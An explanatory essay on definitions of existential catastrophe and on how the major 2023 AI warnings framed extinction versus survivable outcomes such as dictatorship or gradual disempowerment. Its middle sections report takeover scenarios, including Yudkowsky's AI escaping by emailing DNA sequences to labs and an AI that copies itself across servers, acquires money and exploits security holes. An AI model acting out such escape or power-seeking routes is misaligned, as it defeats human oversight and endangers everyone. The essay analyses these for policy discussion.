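# Why the AI warnings of 2023 spoke of extinction, and what they left out

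## What counts as an existential catastrophe besides extinction?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. An existential risk is the risk of one. Researchers use the terms to discuss nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together. Human extinction is the clearest example, but people could live through others, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

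In 2023, worry about existential risk from AI reached a wide public, mostly through warnings about extinction, a narrower category. The best-known was a 22-word sentence on "the risk of extinction from AI", which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published on 30 May. It doesn't mention existential catastrophes that people survive. Whether that omission mattered depends partly on what "existential risk" covers besides extinction, and on whether there were good reasons to define it so broadly.

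### The definitions

The wide definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Victims can recover from an "endurable" danger, or at least cope with it. A "terminal" danger kills them or permanently and severely damages their prospects. Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence, so an outcome can be terminal without causing death. An existential risk is a terminal risk for everyone at once, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

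Bostrom divided these risks into four classes and took their names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The definitions of three use the term "posthumanity", meaning a society of technologically enhanced people with far longer lives and stronger minds.

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
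- **Crunches:** human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman society arises, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have gone or almost gone.

Bostrom placed AI in more than one class from the beginning. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, among the bangs, where it wipes people out, and among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the wrong goals. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs but gave the shrieks "substantial probability".

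Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) dropped the poetic names and rebuilt the scheme around "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could feasibly get. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching that point. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses without recovering, levels off, or keeps collapsing and rebuilding. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity in good shape but later loses its prospects. Bostrom listed this last class mainly for completeness, since people alive today can do little about it except get the earlier stages right.

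The most popular version of the idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and sorts the catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

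All of these definitions cover more than extinction, but people were using "existential" to mean "extinction" well before 2023. In 2013, Bostrom complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. A later post for the research group Convergence Analysis found the same mistake in essays and podcasts by people who knew the field well. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives the wide definition and then states that it will use the two terms interchangeably, which is reasonable in a review about extinction. The publicity of 2023 was therefore not the only cause of the narrowing.

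### Why outcomes that people survive belong in the same class

The reasoning starts from a thought experiment that Bostrom borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only the second war would deprive humanity of that future.

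Bostrom roughly estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of ordinary length. The eight billion or so people alive now are less than a millionth of that number. Anyone who gives future lives anything close to the weight of present ones must then conclude that nearly all the loss from extinction is the loss of those future lives.

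But if the loss lies in humanity's future, it doesn't depend on the deaths. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is a lesser disaster than one that kills everyone only because the survivors can presumably rebuild. If they can't, because the easily mined coal and metal ores have run out, the war destroys most of the same future as extinction would. A tyranny that lasted as long as the species would do much the same damage without a war. Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the choice may make the child's whole life worse.

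Some people reject this argument's premises. In the survey *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists several groups who may not think early extinction so terrible. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for particular people, and it is unclear what their view implies about people who never come to exist. Others care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or believe that humans harm other animals so much that the planet would be better off without us. Greaves points out that even these people would probably want a word for the wider category, and would probably include a permanent high-tech tyranny in it. On some of their views, the tyranny would be worse than extinction. So the case for counting outcomes that people survive does not depend entirely on Parfit's arithmetic. Bostrom also offered other grounds,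 including the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that humanity's future is a shared project to which the living owe some loyalty.

### Why the wider definition needs a judgement of value

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is convenient because people who disagree about what is good can still agree on whether it has happened. Greaves refines the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth ("premature" because the physics of the universe will eventually end all life). However, Greaves rejects this purely descriptive definition as too narrow to cover what researchers in the field worry about.

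The replacement that Greaves favours treats extinction as a measuring stick. Write *V* for the value of the future and E(*V*) for its expected value, which is the average over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. Let *X* be the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Leaving aside some technical questions about which probabilities to use, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

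E(*V*) − E(*V* if *C*) > α × [E(*V*) − E(*V* if *X*)]

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. In words, the event must destroy most of what extinction would destroy.

One of Greaves's test cases is a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover and 0 after extinction, and life under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover leaves an expected value of about 1. The loss is 99, so the event qualifies on either setting of α. That seems right, since a slim chance of escape shouldn't disqualify it. But if someone judges life under the same regime to be 60% as good as what would otherwise have come, the loss falls to about 40, and the takeover no longer qualifies on either setting. The regime and its chance of falling are the same in both calculations, so the result changes only because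 of the opinion about how good its subjects' lives are.

Bostrom accepted part of this point in 2013. He treated extinction and permanent stagnation as descriptive categories, but held that identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about value. That seems correct, since an observer could recognise that technology had permanently stopped advancing without having a view on whether it should have. But calling this a catastrophe would still require a value judgement.

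Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, roughly that one should add up welfare, that people should use technology to transcend their biology, and that the far future matters enormously. They argue that most people do not share these assumptions, so a field that speaks for "humanity" should not build them into its central term. The objection is strong against the idea that a comfortable world which never colonises space has suffered a disaster on the scale of extinction, but much weaker against counting a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, since hardly any moral tradition would defend one.

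The category also excludes permanent losses that fall just short of drastic, though these still matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, questions why only drastic losses should count. In its main example, the world's governments can cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but only by forming a world government that makes all later civilisation 5% worse. If they do so, no existential catastrophe occurs, but on the paper's assumptions they have made a bad trade.

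### Four scenarios

Four AI scenarios show how the schemes differ when applied. In the first, someone uses an AI system to help design a virus that kills every human. In the second, a ruling group uses AI to watch and police the population so effectively that nobody can ever remove the group from power. In the third, nobody acts maliciously, but firms, voters and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people live comfortably but have no influence over anything that matters. Researchers call this slow loss of influence *gradual disempowerment*. In the fourth, a world authority frightened by AI permanently bans all new technology.

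| Scenario | 2002 scheme | 2013 scheme | Ord's scheme | Does "extinction" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship | Shriek (crunch if it halts progress) | Flawed realisation (stagnation if it halts progress) | Unrecoverable dystopia | No |
| Comfortable loss of influence | Whimper, at the nearest | Flawed realisation, if the future loses most of its value | Unrecoverable dystopia, on the same condition | No |
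| Endless technology freeze | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateau) | Unrecoverable dystopia, by elimination | No |

The pandemic is easy to classify in ordinary English. But Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, and an AI civilisation that outlived its makers might qualify. The death of every human being could then count as a flawed realisation (Bostrom's example is a rich future run by machines that feel nothing) or, if the successors flourished, as no existential catastrophe at all. Few people outside philosophy would describe it that way, and a public warning has to use the ordinary sense, in which extinction means that all humans have died and left no descendants.

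The comfortable loss of influence is the hardest case to classify. It is gradual and irrevocable, like Bostrom's "whimper", but he defined a whimper by the disappearance of nearly everything valuable, and people in this scenario still have homes, friends and good dinners. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) handle it better by treating "permanent human disempowerment" as a separate endpoint beside extinction and irreversible collapse, one that could occur even if people survive and prosper materially. They also admit that calling it existential involves a judgement about which forms of influence matter, and for whom. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a starker version, in which a superintelligent AI takes all power from humans and builds a future of almost no value, but keeps the species from extinction, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

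Ord wrote that irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. Because civilisation would survive such a freeze, "dystopia" is the only one of Ord's three categories that could cover it, though the word is odd for a world that might be about as pleasant as this one. The freeze could still lead to extinction in the very long run, as Bostrom noted of stagnation generally, because a species that cannot leave the Earth will die when the ageing sun makes the planet uninhabitable. But that is perhaps a billion years away, and people are unlikely to think of it when they hear a warning about extinction from AI.

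### Present harms are a different matter

If people who debate the dangers of AI divide them into "extinction" and "everything else", they group the outcomes just described with very different harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity can recover, and has little to do with how much people suffer. In Bostrom's deliberately severe example, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, and terminal for many of the people it persecuted, but it would be endurable in his sense because humanity could eventually recover. Ord likewise excludes "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. Bostrom added that an endurable risk need be neither acceptable nor minor, so classifying biased hiring software this way does not belittle the people who work on the problem.

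Present harms can be early steps towards a permanent one. Workers who lose their jobs to AI also lose some bargaining power. If that happened everywhere, and people then lost the political means to reverse it, the result would be gradual disempowerment. Each of those two conditions needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this, arguing that people who delegate decisions to machines may keep the right to overrule them, the option of replacing them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A government that tracks dissidents with face recognition is doing harm now, and a journalist can document it. Showing that no later generation could ever stop it would take a further argument about the future, and in that respect a warning of permanent dictatorship is as speculative as a warning of extinction.

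## What did the main AI warnings of 2023 say could go wrong?

The CAIS statement is only one sentence long, so it isn't enough to show that the public warnings of 2023 narrowed existential catastrophe to extinction. Six other warnings from that year either reached a very large audience or had government backing: an open letter, a magazine article, a run of interviews and talks by one scientist, a position paper by two dozen researchers, a prime minister's speech and an international declaration. Some of their writers and speakers feared only that everyone would die. Others allowed for a permanent disaster that people survive, and a few phrases are hard to classify.

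### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, and most newspapers reported it a week later. The institute is a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. In the letter, it asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. According to the institute's newsletter, the signers included Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio mattered most for the letter's scientific standing because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on the methods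 behind modern AI.

The letter presents four dangers as questions: whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda; whether to automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"; whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

The letter never uses the word "extinction". Its closest phrase is "replace us", which could mean that humans die out, as the Neanderthals did, or only that they lose their jobs, as typists did when offices bought computers. The verb just before it, "obsolete", fits the second meaning better. "Loss of control of our civilization" is broader still, because humans could lose control while everyone stayed alive. If that loss were permanent and deprived humanity of most of its future, it would be an existential catastrophe by any of the definitions that Bostrom and Ord proposed.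 So the letter, the first big warning of the year, came closer to the broad category of existential catastrophe than the CAIS statement did two months later.

The footnotes cover a similar range, citing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, but also the "stochastic parrots" paper, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors criticised large language models.

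The letter says little about concentrated power. It objects to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions, and it calls for institutions that can cope with disruptions "especially to democracy". These concerns are about who holds power now and how rough the transition could be. The letter does not raise the possibility that a ruler could use AI to stay in office permanently.

### Yudkowsky's reply in TIME

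Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, refused to sign the letter because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation". In an article for Time on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those of 2023, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", along with "all biological life on Earth".

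His argument is roughly that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI care about people, so by default it won't. It would then have a reason to kill them, because it could use their atoms for something else. It would win any fight, since it would think far faster than its opponents and could get out of its computers, for instance by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with such an AI would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

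Yudkowsky accepted that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new scientific insight, but he held that failure would kill everyone. He raised only one other danger in the article, that companies might unknowingly create conscious digital minds and own them, and he called it "an aside".

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He said states should shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold, and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied having called for nuclear strikes and explained that he had meant countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation.

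Such a prediction is easy to repeat. The BusinessWorld newspaper column *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (early April 2023) opened by quoting three sentences of it, followed by the question "Do I have your attention now?"

### What Hinton said after leaving Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, announced at the start of May that he had left Google. He gave his warning in interviews and conference talks rather than in a single statement, and it changed with the audience.

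Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google in an interview with the *New York Times*. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) led with his regret that it is hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. When the BBC asked what he had in mind, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own sub-goals, and the robots arrive at "I need to get more power" (*AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). He told *MIT Technology Review* that AI systems would become much more intelligent than people, and asked, "How do we survive that?" WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* brought that line to a wider public and also covered his fears that people would use AI to sway elections and fight wars. The article also says that Russia might use AI to dominate its own citizens,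 but those words are the reporter's, not Hinton's.

Hinton went furthest at a conference two days after the *New York Times* interview, where he said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Digital intelligence might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", and after that, maybe not. He was describing extinction without using the word. In his scenario, people live under the control of machines only for a period before they disappear.

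Hinton at first proposed little. He told the BBC that he didn't think development should stop, partly because China would pull ahead if America paused, and he told the conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to push. He made a more specific proposal at the Collision technology conference in Toronto, where AFP's *'Godfather of AI' urges governments to face dangers* (2023) dates his appearance to 28 June. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* quotes his estimate that 99 very smart people were improving AI for every one working out how to stop it from taking over. He suggested that governments encourage the big companies to make those numbers more even.

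At Collision, Hinton also described six dangers, which CTV News listed as bias, battle robots, joblessness, echo chambers, existential risk and fake news. Only existential risk concerned extinction. He didn't give the six equal weight. He called bias "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things", according to The Logic, and when a *Nature* editorial complained that talk of existential risk distracts from actual risks, he insisted that the existential risk was real too. In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton said that in May 2023 he had wanted to warn about superintelligent AI taking control, although he considered misuse by people more urgent. His warning centred on this loss of control, which he thought might lead to extinction.

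The press did not always distinguish between the two. Lazarus (2023) wrote in the second sentence of *The godfather of AI*, a magazine profile from the first week of May, that Hinton now believed AI "could wipe out humanity".

### The CAIS statement beside them

Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May. It is much less detailed than the pause letter. It states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposes no policy and doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone. It also doesn't mention loss of control, the central concern of everyone else discussed so far.

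A short preamble refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" but doesn't name any of them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that this preamble was more than twice as long as the one-sentence statement. DW quoted from both but took its headline from the statement. The Center for AI Safety also drew on the statement for the headline of its own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

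### The researchers' paper of October

Five months later, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) was a much broader warning. A notice of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, dates the paper to 24 October, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The paper has 24 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and researchers from Chinese universities. At least seven had signed the CAIS statement: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Anca Dragan.

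The paper's worst case is "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity", together with a large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere. "Or even" puts the two outcomes on one scale, with extinction at the far end. A marginalised humanity would still be alive, so a prominent warning had finally named a final outcome other than extinction. Jan Brauner, one of the paper's 24 authors, had warned of "human marginalization or even extinction" a few months earlier, in an August article for Time that he wrote with Alan Chan.

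Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to that end. In the first, AI systems with undesirable goals win people's trust, acquire money, copy themselves across the world's servers and exploit security holes in the software that runs banks, armies and governments. In the second, people may hand over influence without being deceived. Once AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that still pays people to check the systems' decisions will lose to a rival that has stopped checking. Governments and militaries face the same pressure. One role after another passes to AI, for reasons that seem sensible each time, until human intervention no longer works. This process is now called gradual disempowerment, a term that became common well over a year after the paper appeared.

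Bengio and colleagues devoted one sentence to concentrated power, warning that if a small group controlled AI, the technology could "cement" or worsen global inequality, or enable automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. "Cement" suggests lasting inequality between people or countries, but the paper never describes a tyranny that nobody can remove. It also treats misinformation and discrimination as harms "already evident today", and says that dealing with these and preparing for later dangers is "*not* a question of either/or".

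The demands are the most detailed of the year. Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, and should protect whistleblowers. Governments should be ready both to license and to pause the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

Even so, the paper says very little about outcomes that people survive. It uses the single word "marginalization" without explaining what life would be like for a marginalised humanity or why that belongs beside extinction. A reader new to the idea could easily take it for a milder problem.

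### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) addressed the British public from the Royal Society on 26 October, the same day his government released its own analysis of the risks. He seemed to rank the dangers, starting with chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism, then crimes such as cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said humanity might "lose control of AI completely" only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases".

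Sunak's next sentence begins with "Indeed" and quotes the CAIS statement in full, so he treated loss of control and extinction as the same danger. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, and that some experts think it will never happen. His proposals were modest compared with those made in March. He wanted no rush to regulate, a new AI Safety Institute to test models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and an international panel of experts.

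Sunak's speech placed extinction among the least likely cases, but it reached many people as a speech about extinction. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with the extinction sentence and presented it as Sunak's own and as the main point of the speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, also put loss of control and extinction first, and thought the nickname "Dr Doom" fit parts of the speech.

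The summit met at Bletchley Park the following week. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and it comes closest to mentioning loss of control when it refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They also listed fairness, bias and privacy as needing attention, and called all of these issues "critically important".

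"Catastrophic" could describe the death of everyone or a cyber-attack that shuts a country's hospitals for a month, so the word leaves open whether the harm would be permanent. Such vagueness is probably to be expected in a text that 28 governments had to accept. The signatories promised one another to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to them, and support a network of researchers, rather than making demands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) traces the mandate for that regular scientific assessment to this meeting.

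### The seven warnings compared

In the table, "yes" means the writer or speaker presented the outcome as something AI could cause. "Partly" means the wording touches on the outcome or could be read that way.

| Warning | Extinction | Loss of control | Dystopia or concentrated power | Stagnation | Gradual loss | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (22 March) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
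| Yudkowsky in TIME (29 March) | Yes | Yes, as the cause of extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Hinton (May and June) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| CAIS statement (30 May) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Managing AI Risks* (24 October) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sunak's speech (26 October) | Yes, by quotation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration (1–2 November) | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

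A few of these marks are debatable. The pause letter gets "partly" for gradual loss because minds that first outnumber people and then make them obsolete suggest a slow process, but the letter never describes one. Hinton's "passing phase" might deserve the same mark, but he spoke of AI realising "very quickly" that it should get more control, which is closer to a seizure of power. The October paper gets "yes" for concentrated power because of one sentence about a few powerful actors. That mark would become "partly" if the column required a dystopia that nobody could leave.

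Five of the seven warnings in the table mention present harms, so the table doesn't support the claim that public warnings in general narrowed to extinction. Only Yudkowsky's article and the CAIS statement give extinction as the sole bad outcome, and Yudkowsky explained that it would follow from a loss of control. Seven people who signed the CAIS statement in May also put their names to a warning of "marginalization or even extinction" in October, so the statement's narrowness is poor evidence of what its signatories believed.

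The case that the warnings narrowed to extinction is stronger for what the public heard. Editors put extinction in the headline or first lines when they covered the CAIS statement, Hinton and Sunak, even though Hinton and Sunak had also raised other dangers. The CAIS statement was also easier to repeat than the October paper, because it was a single sentence that a prime minister could read out in full. But these few headlines may not represent the coverage as a whole, and some evidence points the other way. The pause letter, which more than 27,000 people had signed by early May, never used the word "extinction", and WHYY and CTV News listed several dangers.

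Another problem with treating the five broader warnings as a rebuttal is that most of their breadth comes from present harms and from misuse, such as fraud or home-made weapons. Those are good reasons to worry about AI, but humanity could recover from nearly all of them, so they don't cover the rest of what Bostrom and Ord meant by existential catastrophe. Sunak's speech mentioned terrorists, fraudsters and human extinction, but not the possibility that a government might use AI to make itself impossible to remove. A meeting of governments would be unlikely to agree on that warning, but Hinton and Yudkowsky didn't need such agreement and didn't give the warning either.

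The wider idea appeared mainly as "loss of control", which all the warnings except the CAIS statement mention in some form. Humanity could lose control of AI and still survive, but speakers who used the phrase seldom said whether they meant that or extinction. Hinton and Sunak went straight from loss of control to the end of humanity. Only the October paper explicitly links it to an outcome that people might survive.

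Permanent stagnation is missing from every row. This is less surprising than it looks, because all seven warnings were about a technology moving too fast, and a permanent halt might result from taking the remedy too far. The pause letter seems to anticipate this objection, since it promised a "long AI summer" and said it was not calling for a pause in AI development generally. Yudkowsky asked for a moratorium with no end date. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so he presumably expected a long wait, but he never discussed what humanity would lose if the wait didn't end.

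## Why did the one-sentence statement name only extinction?

The CAIS statement named one danger from AI, extinction, and gave no cause or remedy, which made it the barest of the year's warnings. On the day they published it, its organisers mostly explained to several reporters why it was so short. Their explanation doesn't settle why it named extinction, since a sentence of the same length could have named a different outcome, or two outcomes.

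### From an idea to 350 names

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. He had been worried since 2012, when Hinton's online lectures persuaded him that the methods behind modern AI might produce a superintelligence within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about the problem. For most of his time in the field, he said, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

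Krueger's own writing had focused on survival for years. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how each of 29 areas of technical research might affect humanity's "long-term prospects for survival as a species". In April 2023, Krueger took the subject to a general audience in *Facing ai extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist* (Krueger, 2023). He recalled that the White House press secretary had been unable to stop laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die", the phrase from Yudkowsky's article. Krueger thought it wasn't crazy, and he wanted to know why more experts weren't speaking up.

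The statement came out less than six weeks later, organised by CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks. According to the *New York Times* report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), they first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By 30 May there were more than 350 signatories, among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its press release, CAIS also drew attention to signatories who wrote the standard AI textbooks and to professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. CAIS had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

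The companies' support was new. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter in March and had rejected its main demand. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the new 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it no longer called for a pause.

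In the preamble about "a broad spectrum" of risks, printed above the sentence, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also explained what it wanted the statement to do. CAIS wrote that it was still difficult to voice concern about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that a short statement might open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. The term comes from game theory, where a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately feared extinction might keep quiet for years because she expected her colleagues to laugh, while they kept quiet for the same reason. She could learn from an anonymous survey that such colleagues existed, but from a public list of names she would also learn who they were, and they would learn about one another.

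The preamble speaks of "risks" in the plural throughout. Only in the statement itself does the plural shrink to a single outcome.

### The reasons for keeping it short

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short so that it could unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He gave the Associated Press much the same reason. He told Meyer that a longer statement can lose its core message, and that "people might object to small details".

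Every claim added to a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign, and the combined effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and a typical expert has a 95% chance of accepting each one. If the chances are independent, only about 60% of experts would accept the whole letter (0.95^10). In reality, someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the others, so the loss would be smaller. The pause letter had already run into this problem, since a scientist might share all its fears and still think that six months was the wrong length of time or that a pause was the wrong remedy.

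Hendrycks also told Roose that CAIS hadn't wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because "it dilutes the message". He was explaining why the statement proposed no actions for governments or companies, such as licensing large models. A reader could easily mistake this for an explanation of the missing outcomes, but he did not say that mentioning dictatorship or lost control would have diluted the message. His reasoning could be stretched to cover a long list of dangers, and his comment to Meyer about losing the core message is general enough to allow that, but adding one more outcome would not have made the list long.

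Meyer suspected a less flattering reason for the missing policies. He thought the lack of detail was a big part of the statement's appeal to company leaders, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. This is compatible with what Hendrycks said, since a statement without demands is easy to sign both for worried scientists and for executives who want to avoid restrictions.

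None of this explains why the statement used the word "extinction". If CAIS had cared only about length, it could have written "Mitigating existential risk from AI", which would have shortened the statement from 22 words to 20 and covered every outcome in Bostrom's and Ord's classifications. Adding "or permanent dictatorship" after "extinction" would have lengthened it to 25 words.

A wider wording seems, if anything, better suited to building a broad coalition. Anyone who thinks the world should work to prevent extinction ought to agree that it should also work to prevent anything comparably bad, and some people who find extinction far-fetched but fear a permanent tyranny could have signed too. In practice, naming a second outcome might have started an argument about whether it was comparably bad, which depends on a value judgement in a way that the badness of extinction mostly doesn't.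 Mentioning dictatorship might also have put off some of CAIS's signatories in China and Russia, though none of the organisers gave that as a reason.

### The reasons for the word

The taboo that Krueger described is the better explanation. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. To correct that, CAIS needed a claim that people were reluctant to make in public. Bias and misinformation were already respectable concerns, so hundreds of signatures on a statement about them would not have surprised anyone.

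Krueger came closest to explaining the choice of "extinction" directly, in the Associated Press story that Cheddar ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn*. He said that people used to mock him for his concerns. He was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and could see many ways for things to go badly, but he said the risk that was "historically the most controversial" was extinction, specifically from AI systems that get out of control. On this account, extinction belonged in the sentence because it was the hardest risk to talk about, which doesn't imply that it was the only risk or the likeliest.

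"Existential risk" would probably have done less to weaken the taboo against talking about everyone dying. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, quoted the Biden administration's new plan for AI research, which called for work on "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks). American officials could therefore already use the broader term in a planning document the same spring that a press secretary laughed at the idea of everyone dying. Two incidents aren't much evidence, but they suggest that the taboo applied to mentioning death rather than to the technical term.

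The taboo explains why the sentence had to name extinction, but not why extinction had to be the only outcome named. The most plausible reason is that the statement was meant to create common knowledge, and a second outcome would have made it ambiguous. If the sentence had said "extinction or permanent dictatorship", readers couldn't have told which signatories feared which, and a nervous executive could have claimed afterwards to have meant only the second. Neither Hendrycks nor Krueger gave reporters this explanation, so it is a reconstruction, but it fits their stated aim.

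Hendrycks also gave a plainer reason. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" and that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". He sincerely believed that AI could cause extinction, and he also believed in dangers that the statement left out.

### What CAIS wrote elsewhere

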